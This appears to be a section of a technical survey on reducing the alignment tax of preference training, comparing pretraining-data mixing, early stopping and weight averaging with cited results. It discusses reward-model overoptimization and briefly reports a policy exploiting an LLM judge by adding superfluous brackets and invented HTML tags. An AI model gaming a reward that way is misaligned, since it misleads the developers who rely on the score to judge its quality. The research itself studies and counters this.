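A full run had 256,000 episodes, which means 500 iterations, 4,000 updates and about two million pretraining documents. Prompts and responses could each have up to 1,000 tokens, and the models had a context window of 2,000 tokens. If the documents filled that window, at least eight ninths of the training tokens came from the pretraining corpus. Every update added the pretraining gradient to the reward gradient.

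### A forward KL to the text

Apart from a constant, the added term is a forward KL. If $p$ is the distribution of pretraining documents and $H(p) = -\sum_d p(d) \log p(d)$ is its entropy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(d)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - H(p)$$

The entropy depends only on the text, so maximizing the average log-probability is the same as minimizing the KL from the text to the policy. Lambert derives the same identity for SFT, with demonstrations in place of documents.

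The pretraining term pulls the policy toward the pretraining text, while the KL penalty pulls it toward the starting model. Suppose a phrase has the same continuation 70% of the time in the corpus, and the starting model gives that continuation a probability of 0.6. The forward KL from the text to the policy is then 0.022 nats. It falls to zero if the policy moves to 0.7 and returns to 0.022 at 0.79, so the pretraining term treats 0.6 and 0.79 about equally. A KL penalty to the starting model would be zero at 0.6 and 0.082 nats at 0.79. The pretraining term therefore lets the model change a great deal as long as it still predicts documents well, and it rewards predicting all of the text, including its errors and stereotypes.

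How much protection an ability gets depends on how many of the documents involve it. If one document in a hundred were in French, each update would include about five French documents. An ability that almost no document involves gets almost no direct protection. The forward direction does help protect what is in the sample, because the loss grows without limit as the policy's probability for a real passage approaches zero.

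The toy model used for the KL penalty shows why this can work where raising β does not. With β = 0.5 and k = 2, training a single parameter θ improved the response to the training prompts but lowered the log-odds of a correct French translation by 4, reducing its probability from 0.9 to 0.14. Suppose the model also has a second parameter φ, which raises the log-odds of the correct translation and has no effect on the training prompts. Without pretraining data, φ stays at zero because nothing in the objective depends on it. If the pretraining sample contains such translations, correct 90% of the time, any γ above zero moves φ. At the optimum, φ is 4, the probability of the correct translation returns to 0.90, and that of the good response remains 0.45.

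In this toy model, the pretraining term repairs the damage by changing a weight that doesn't affect the reward, so the policy learns just as much as before. A model with billions of weights plausibly has many directions in weight space that don't affect the reward. But it can't have enough of them to repair the damage without lowering reward, because in practice reward falls as γ rises.

The size of γ also affects how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the pretraining corpus. If the starting model already predicts the corpus about as well as it can, the gradient of the pretraining term is close to zero. It starts to oppose the reward gradient only after reward training has made the predictions worse, and the policy settles where the two gradients balance. With a small γ, the policy predicts the corpus much worse at that point than the pretrained model did.

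### What InstructGPT recovered

The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter model with worked examples in the prompt. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic, F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
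| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation, accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

This is strong evidence for the pretraining term, because the PPO and PPO-ptx runs began from the same SFT model and differed mainly in γ. Ouyang and colleagues monitored SQuADv2 and DROP while choosing γ, so translation and HellaSwag are the fairer tests, and the term helped on both. It also reversed PPO's decline on QuAC, a conversational question-answering dataset, where GPT-3 scored 45.38, PPO 36.00 and PPO-ptx 46.99. HellaSwag is close to the pretraining task, which may be why PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 there.

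The table omits the published SFT scores because they come from a different SFT model than the one used to start the RL runs. The starting model's SFT mix included 10% pretraining data, so even the plain PPO model had trained on some pretraining text after its original pretraining. It still ended 13 BLEU points below GPT-3 on translation.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the recovery was much less complete. On DROP, the 175-billion-parameter models scored 27.53 (GPT-3), 13.08 (PPO) and 15.23 (PPO-ptx), so the pretraining term recovered only 15% of the loss. On translation it recovered 69%. The contrast is sharpest for the 6-billion-parameter models on SQuADv2:

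| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| With worked examples | 62.33 | 52.34 | 63.78 |
| Without | 58.66 | 47.42 | 47.23 |

With examples, PPO-ptx recovered everything, and without them it recovered nothing.

Most of the remaining gap on DROP probably comes from the form of the answers. In one DROP question the correct answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right, but only a third of its words match, so its F1 is about 0.5. Preference training favours full sentences, and a few examples of short answers in the prompt restore the short form. The scores of the separately trained SFT model fit this explanation, rising from 15.79 on DROP without examples to 35.85 with them, slightly above GPT-3. Web documents give the policy practice at reading and arithmetic, but they don't teach it to answer users in a few words. On translation,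 PPO-ptx remained about three BLEU points short even with examples, which looks more like real forgetting.

### Choosing γ and paying for the data

Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by training the 1.3-billion-parameter model at a range of values. Values of 20 or more eliminated the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP, which no value of β did. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but labelers' ratings seemed to depend little on its exact value. Some of the lost reward may therefore have come from the reward model's mistakes, which a policy with weaker anchors can exploit. A γ of 27.8 worked well for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Overall, labelers liked PPO-ptx responses about as much as plain PPO responses, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

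The number of documents matters separately from γ. With γ fixed, more documents leave the average gradient unchanged but make it less noisy, and the noise falls with the square root of their number. Ouyang and colleagues tried three ratios of documents to episodes:

- At 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, even though the objective included a term for keeping it low.
- At 8, the ratio they adopted, training took twice as long as without pretraining data.
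- At 32, preliminary runs got better ratings from labelers, but training took several times as long.

Doubling the length of this stage added little to OpenAI's total computation. The 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The relative increase is larger for developers who use more of their computation on reinforcement learning.

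Mixing in pretraining data also made training more stable. Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ for the two smaller model sizes. Every run without pretraining data diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate.

Many developers can't use the method in its original form because they don't have the pretraining data. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) raises this problem for robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, where replay would need proprietary corpora. Developers have the same problem with language models whose makers publish the weights but not the data. Lambert notes that the documents can come from another dataset. The forward KL is then measured against that dataset, so the term protects the abilities that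 the substitute data exercises and pulls the model toward its style and mix of topics.

### Later recipes

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, applied the PPO-ptx objective to a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model. They tested it on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from 52 subjects, with worked examples in the prompt. Scores fell after PPO, and adding pretraining data reduced the fall. This agrees with the InstructGPT result, but the comparison is hard to interpret because they list the pretraining loss as part of PPO-max, their recommended recipe, yet show PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models in their chart.

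Two years later, a much larger model was trained with a version of the term. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, describes an auxiliary "PTX loss" in its reinforcement learning stage. The team computes this loss on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in that stage.

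The rest of Kimi K2's objective makes this addition more important than it might seem. For each problem $x$, the previous version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $K$ responses, and training minimizes the average of

$$\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the mean reward of the $K$ responses and τ controls how far one update can go. The log-ratio looks like the one in a KL penalty, but $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves along with training. It limits each step and leaves the total drift free. The PTX loss is the only regularizer in *Kimi K2*'s description of the algorithm with a fixed target.

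InstructGPT's random sample of documents covered each ability about as often as the pretraining corpus did, including abilities that nobody had thought to check. With hand-picked samples, developers can give a rare but valuable skill far more weight than its share of the corpus, but they protect only what they think to include. *Kimi K2* credits the loss with a substantial improvement in generalization across domains. Its description of the loss includes neither a coefficient nor a comparison with a run that lacked the term, so it is much weaker evidence than InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

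The Kimi Team's next major report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), does not mention the PTX loss. Its reinforcement learning objective uses the same kind of log-ratio to the previous policy and adds a rule that ignores the gradient from any token whose probability has changed too much since the responses were sampled. Its account of the algorithm also covers reward functions and response length. The omission suggests that the team dropped the PTX loss but doesn't prove it, because *Kimi K2* also leaves the loss out of its main formula and introduces it in a separate paragraph.

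If the team did drop it, this would fit a pattern Lambert describes, in which regularizers other than the KL penalty appear in one model's recipe and disappear from the next. He still calls the KL penalty the most popular choice as of 2026. One family of models is too little evidence to show how common pretraining-loss mixing is now, particularly since the leading American laboratories publish few details of their training.

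There are reasons why developers might need it less than OpenAI did in 2022. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, *Kimi K2.5* reports gains on three text-only benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a language model that its researchers pretrained from scratch, saving checkpoints along the way. SFT consistently lowered scores on general benchmarks outside reasoning, while reinforcement learning (RL) left them largely unchanged. If this holds more widely, mixing in pretraining text is more useful during SFT than during RL.

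Neither result shows that the problem has gone away. The three benchmarks in *Kimi K2.5* test knowledge and reasoning, which reinforcement learning on visual problems also exercises. When the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT's largest remaining loss in the benchmark table above was in translation, and a higher GPQA score is little evidence about translation.

### The likelihood term in DPO

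Some versions of DPO also add a next-token loss, which is easy to confuse with pretraining-loss mixing because the formulas look alike. Pang and colleagues proposed one in 2024. As Lambert presents it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, including any written-out reasoning, $|y_w|$ is its length in tokens, and α sets the weight of the new term.

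The term addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose two one-token responses each start with a probability of 0.2 under both the policy and the reference. Training then lowers the preferred one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the likelihood term rises from 1.61 to 2.30. With α = 1, the total loss rises from 2.30 to 2.89, so training no longer favours the change.

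This term is also a forward KL, but it is measured against the preferred responses in the preference dataset, so it covers as narrow a range of text as a KL penalty on the same prompts. To get the effect of PPO-ptx, developers would have to add pretraining documents to DPO training.

Developers may also add such a term for reasons other than preventing forgetting. *Citrus* (2025), which describes a medical language model, uses SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference policy. SimPO proved sensitive to the learning rate, so the team added a likelihood loss to stabilize it. The training set had about 50,000 examples from the same source as the earlier SFT data, so the added loss did not train the model on text from outside that source. Zheng and colleagues add a next-token loss on the preferred response when they fit their reward model, so that the reward model also learns to imitate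 good responses. This loss changes the scores used to train the policy but does not limit how far the policy moves.

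## Early stopping

Early stopping leaves the training objective unchanged and limits how much training the chosen checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) has had. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, then after $T$ updates

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|$$

The right-hand side is the length of the path the weights have taken during training, which is the farthest the model can be from its starting point. With Adam, the usual optimizer, one update moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 3,000 updates can move a weight by at most about 0.003. The limit is the same whether a change helps or harms the model.

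Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in PPO without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Stopping halfway would then leave about a quarter of the full run's KL.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how true quality changes as a policy drifts, but measuring this with people would have taken too many labels. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human labelers. The experiment ran as follows:

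1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% served as a test set.
2. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.
3. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked its score under both reward models.

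The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and the starting policy scores 0. The value of $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $b$ was smaller for larger proxies, so a policy could drift further from its start before a larger proxy misled it.

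The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. If training stops at distance $xd^*$, the gold score is $x(1 - \log x)$ times its peak value, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

| KL at the stopping point, relative to the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gold score |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The stopping point doesn't have to be exact, and stopping too early loses less of the possible gain than stopping too late. If KL grows with the square of the number of updates, half the ideal number of updates still gives 85% of the possible gain, while twice the ideal number gives only 61%. The formula behind these figures is less reliable for very short runs, because its slope is infinite at the start.

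Later experiments found the same rise and fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, much smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it for DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's judgments of summaries instead of a gold score. Their runs with a weak constraint on KL did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula's logarithmic term.

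### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also repeated PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the KL level off sooner, so they called its effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping". On this evidence, a developer could get any gold score reached with a penalty by stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment.

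In this experiment, the proxy score at a given KL was higher with a penalty than without, but the gold reward was not measurably higher. The theory of the KL penalty predicts the higher proxy score, because the optimum $\pi^*$ has the highest reward of any policy with its KL, and a penalized run approaches that optimum while an unpenalized run only passes through the same KL.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the difference in proxy reward means the penalized model has learned a different policy, which may have kept different abilities. Gao and colleagues measured only reward on instruction-following prompts, so their result cannot show whether it did.

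They also cautioned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the drift from the starting model. This appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

A more recent experiment contradicts the equivalence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and applied early stopping to every run, based on the win rate on training prompts. GPT-4.1 Nano judged how often the final responses beat reference responses:

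| Model size | Before RL | Early stopping only | Early stopping and a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If early stopping could do everything a penalty does, the unpenalized runs should have passed through checkpoints as good as those from the penalized runs. Either they did not, or the stopping signal missed those checkpoints. Ackermann and colleagues' set-up also differed from Gao and colleagues' in two ways that may matter. They made one update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on each update had no effect and an explicit penalty had more to do. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, where its gradient need not be that of reverse KL, instead of in the reward.

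Other evidence is less direct. Coste and colleagues trained policies against single proxies whose training labels were wrong 25% of the time. A KL penalty prevented overoptimization only at a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. A penalty that acts like early stopping would produce this result if it halted the policy well before the gold score peaked. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take longer to reach that KL. The penalty is probably equivalent to early stopping only in some PPO set-ups.

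### Choosing when to stop

No gold score exists in ordinary training, so developers have to rely on other signals.

Training reward and loss require no extra computation to track, but they can keep improving after quality has peaked. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy began to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between DPO loss and summary quality. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing checkpoints by their reward on the training samples the model was most uncertain about, which takes little extra computation. This matched or beat selection on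 a validation set, but it still depends on the training reward and prompts.

**Held-out reward or loss.** Checking a policy with a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did, cannot reveal errors that the two reward models share. A reward model's accuracy before policy training is a poor guide to how long a policy can safely train against it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and only the one with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimization.

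Stopping at the lowest held-out loss can end supervised fine-tuning too early. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models for 16 passes through the data. Judged by held-out loss, the models began to overfit after one pass, but their reward scores and human ratings improved with further passes. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares four checkpoints for each of three agent models. Held-out loss was lowest at step 600 for all three, but two of them did best on the benchmarks at the final step, 1,396.

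Human ratings come closest to measuring what preference training is meant to improve, and Ouyang and colleagues used them to pick their final PPO checkpoints. Ratings are slow to collect and noisy, since their labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. They can also fail to reveal forgetting at all. For example, labelers liked plain PPO and PPO-ptx about equally despite the gap in their benchmark scores.

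With a KL budget, the developer stops training when the KL from the starting policy reaches a chosen value. This needs no labels, but the developer has to know the right value. Gao and colleagues found that the performance of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL when trained against the same proxy, so a budget may transfer between model sizes. It doesn't transfer between methods, because sampling 1,000 responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest has a KL of only 5.9 nats, while PPO needs far more KL for a comparable gain.

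A KL budget also treats all drift alike, although some changes raise KL without affecting reward and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that keeping the policy where the reward model has training data avoided overoptimization even at KLs larger than those where ordinary KL penalties failed. How far a policy can safely move from the starting model therefore seems to depend on the kind of change as well as the KL.

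**A benchmark suite** is the only one of these signals that can directly detect forgetting outside the training prompts, but only for the abilities it tests. It also takes enough resources that developers may run it rarely. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing cluster on which 60% of RLHF runs eventually got worse and the rest kept improving. Stopping after two successive falls in the benchmark score caught 99% of the deteriorating runs and halted 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in training loss caught 38% of the deteriorating runs and halted 25% of the healthy ones.

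These percentages depend on learning curves that Zhang and colleagues wrote into the simulator, so real runs could be much harder to classify. The effect of test frequency is more likely to hold in real runs. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the run usually ended before two falls could occur.

A developer who distrusts all these signals can stop very early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented overoptimization in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

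### Why stopping cannot choose what to keep

Early stopping works best when fine-tuning erodes capabilities slowly. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 256,000 episodes to 512,000, and repeated the run with three random seeds. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above the GPT-3 baseline and ended slightly below it, although pretraining data was mixed in throughout. The pretraining term therefore slowed the decline on these tasks but did not stop it. Training past 256,000 episodes also brought no benefit, so the run could have stopped there without losing anything.

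Choosing a checkpoint is harder when abilities peak at different times, because each checkpoint includes everything the model has gained and lost so far. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with an automatic check of the answers and no regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group of questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but they occurred within one subject and under one reward. Abilities that the training prompts never exercise could easily diverge more.

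Some abilities may disappear before the model has learned anything useful. Suppose the share of the possible reward gain not yet achieved shrinks as $e^{-t/1000}$ after $t$ updates, while one ability decays as $e^{-t/100}$ and another as $e^{-t/10000}$. Stopping at update 693 achieves half the reward gain. By then the model has kept 93% of the slowly decaying ability but only 0.1% of the fast-decaying one. To keep half of the fast-decaying ability, the developer would have to stop at update 69, when the model has achieved only 7% of the reward gain.

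In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model's recall of individuals from pretraining collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on facts about new individuals, before it had learned much about the new ones. No stopping point in that period would have been useful. Replaying pretraining data reduced the collapse and helped the model recover what it had lost, which early stopping cannot do.

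*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a reason to expect forgetting early in fine-tuning. At a constant learning rate, its upper bound on the forgetting caused by one update is largest when the loss on the new task is high, which is usually at the start. The paper proposes taking smaller steps on high-loss batches. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lower learning rates in general can also reduce forgetting, but require many more updates.

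A model may keep the underlying knowledge even when its score falls early in fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they could still interpret them in a prompt until training had run orders of magnitude longer. The time until a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until it lost the underlying representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

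Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language. If preference training works the same way, stopping early would preserve much of a model's knowledge of French, even though the model had already become less likely to use it. However, their fine-tuning data gave direct evidence against the deleted rules, whereas English customer requests contain no evidence about how to answer a French prompt.

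## Model merging

Early stopping can only choose among the models that training passed through. Model merging creates one that training never reached, by averaging the weights from before preference training, $\theta_0$, with the weights from after it, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

At α = 0 the merged model is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the new one. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, merging at α = 0.3 sets it to 0.53. Every weight keeps the same fraction of its change, whether that change improved or damaged the model.

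Comparing five values of β or γ requires training five models, but five values of α can be compared by training one model and evaluating five merges. Each merge takes a single pass over the weights, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either of the models it combines. A developer can therefore choose α from the evaluation results, as long as the tests cover the abilities that matter. Because merging uses no prompts, it can also undo some of the damage to abilities that nobody tested.

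### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input $x$ by one weight and then by another. It outputs $4x$ whether both weights are 2 or both are −2, but averaging those two settings makes both weights 0, so the output is always zero. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less. If it moves them from (2, 2) to (2.2, 1.9), the output goes from $4x$ to $4.18x$, and averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives $4.095x$, which is almost exactly midway.

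Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) recount in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging the weights of two large networks trained from separate random starts gives accuracy no better than guessing. But networks that share part of their training are often connected by a straight path of weights along which error stays low, a property called linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues found such a path between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

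The experiments mainly used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can classify images without further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet but lowered its average accuracy on five related test sets, which included sketches, sculptures and paintings.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five related sets |
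|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Merged at α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The merged model beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on both measures, probably in part because those two made different mistakes. The case where fine-tuning changes only the last layer is easy to analyse, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the pretrained one was more confident on the related datasets. When the two disagreed, the merged model therefore tended to give the answer of whichever was better on that kind of image.

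Good results on data like the training set did not guarantee good results on other data. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 percentage points apart, but accuracy on the related sets varied by as much as 8 points. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or a penalty on distance from the original weights never did better than varying α. The only other method that reached the same trade-off was a running average of the weights during training, which is a kind of merging.

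This is strong evidence for image classifiers. However, the related test sets measured object naming, the same task the model was fine-tuned on. The result might not carry over to a chatbot that gets worse at French after being fine-tuned on a different task.

### Averaging against the other anchors

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on preference training, alongside early stopping, several penalties and replay. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then started preference training from the resulting model and measured the alignment tax against it, so their figures exclude any losses from the ShareGPT fine-tuning.

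For preferences, they used the helpful-and-harmless data from Bai and colleagues. Their main training method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which repeats three steps:

1. The current model writes 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. A reward model scores the responses, and the code keeps the best one for each prompt.
3. The model trains on these 2,048 responses by next-token prediction.

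They ran ten rounds. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense scores first rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing these losses:

| Method | How it limits change | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Fewer rounds | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 and L2 penalties | Charges for moving weights from their starting values | 0.04 to 1 (L1), 0.01 to 0.1 (L2) |
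| LoRA | Builds each update from two small matrices | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalizes squared differences from the old model's outputs | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Subtracts a charge for KL from the reward | 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Replay | Adds random pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| Averaging | Interpolates between old and new weights | α from 0 to 1 |

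The benchmarks covered common sense (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. The methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. At a given reward, averaging preserved more benchmark performance than nearly all the alternatives.

Averaging protected translation, an ability outside the training prompts, even though the preference data consisted of conversations with an assistant and averaging used no translation examples. Early stopping and the L1 and L2 penalties also limit how far the weights move, so smaller movement alone does not explain averaging's advantage. Averaging may do better because it lets training find a high-reward model first and then moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values, while a penalty changes which model training finds.

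With PPO, a larger KL penalty reduced forgetting, but averaging achieved a much better trade-off. The comparison did not include KL coefficients below 0.05. In more than 20 runs with smaller coefficients, training collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward, and the final models were worse than at 0.05. The KL penalty might therefore have done better with a more stable version of PPO.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that even the largest replay sample covered too little of the pretraining data. They give its share as about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but neither figure matches the quantities they report. The sample was four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data, or 1.6 billion tokens, which is 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. The 0.03% figure is the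 share for 400 million tokens.

The small share of French may not be the problem either, since a 1% share of the corpus would still put about 16 million French tokens in the largest sample. The weight of the sampled text in training may matter more. Lin and colleagues changed this weight by changing the amount of text, whereas PPO-ptx sets the two separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that averaging can beat simple replay, but it doesn't show that averaging would beat a well-tuned PPO-ptx.

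Several features of the experiment make the ranking of methods less certain:

- For the comparisons based on rejection sampling, Lin and colleagues did not add the anchors during the ten rounds. They collected the best responses from a completed run and then trained the starting model on them again, with each anchor added. This is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to on-policy reinforcement learning, where forgetting may follow a different pattern.
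- Differences on some benchmarks were small. In the main comparison by Lin and colleagues, the common-sense scores all fell within about two percentage points.
- Reading scores were low, with F1 between roughly 11 and 18. As with InstructGPT on DROP, some of the apparent forgetting may have been a change in the form of the answers.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which reduced the tax in their tests with no loss of reward. This is surprising because α is the weight on the new model in their formula, so at α = 0.2 the merged model would keep all of the reward with only a fifth of the change from preference training. The result would be easier to understand if 0.2 were the weight on the old model. Trying another value takes little compute, so developers should test both 0.2 and 0.8 before relying on the recommendation.

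### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain why averaging works. Each model relies on $n$ features, each of which is unreliable with probability $p$. If two models learn the same task but share only $n_o$ of their features, the averaged model can draw on a wider range of features, which are less likely to fail together. For example, one model might recognize a dog by its shape and the other by the texture of its fur.

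In this theory, the accuracy of each original model is $F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)$, where $F_p$ is an increasing function. The accuracy of the averaged model is

$$F_p\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right)$$

The second square root is the benefit of averaging. It equals 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half of them, and 1, meaning no gain, if they share all of them. Averaging also brings no gain when the two tasks have no classes in common, because one model's features carry no information about the other's task.

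The theory leaves out much of what causes an alignment tax. It assumes all features are orthogonal, so evidence for one class never interferes with evidence for another. Under this assumption, if two tasks are unrelated, the averaged model is exactly as accurate on each task as the model that specializes in it. In a real language model, the two tasks share weights and can interfere. The theory also assumes little noise, a one-layer model, and two tasks with the same number of features and the same number of classes.

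Its most useful prediction is that averaging should help most in a language model's early layers, because these tend to represent basic properties of words, which matter for many tasks. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the others as they were after preference training. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They report the same pattern with PPO and DPO.

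The experiment supports using different ratios in different layers, but it doesn't show that feature diversity is why they help. The changes preference training makes to the early layers might instead be mostly noise, and undoing them would then improve both measures without combining any features.

Lin and colleagues turned the finding into a method called heterogeneous model averaging. It gives each group of layers its own ratio, holds the average ratio fixed, and adjusts the individual ones as follows:

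1. The model after preference training writes responses to prompts from the preference data.
2. The method samples about 2,000 responses from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. It chooses the ratios that make the merged model most likely to write these responses.

The method needs no data on the abilities the developer wants to protect. With three groups of layers, it beat uniform averaging for every training algorithm tested. With six or nine groups it still beat uniform averaging, but the trade-off was slightly worse than with three. Going from three groups to nine raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfit the preference data.

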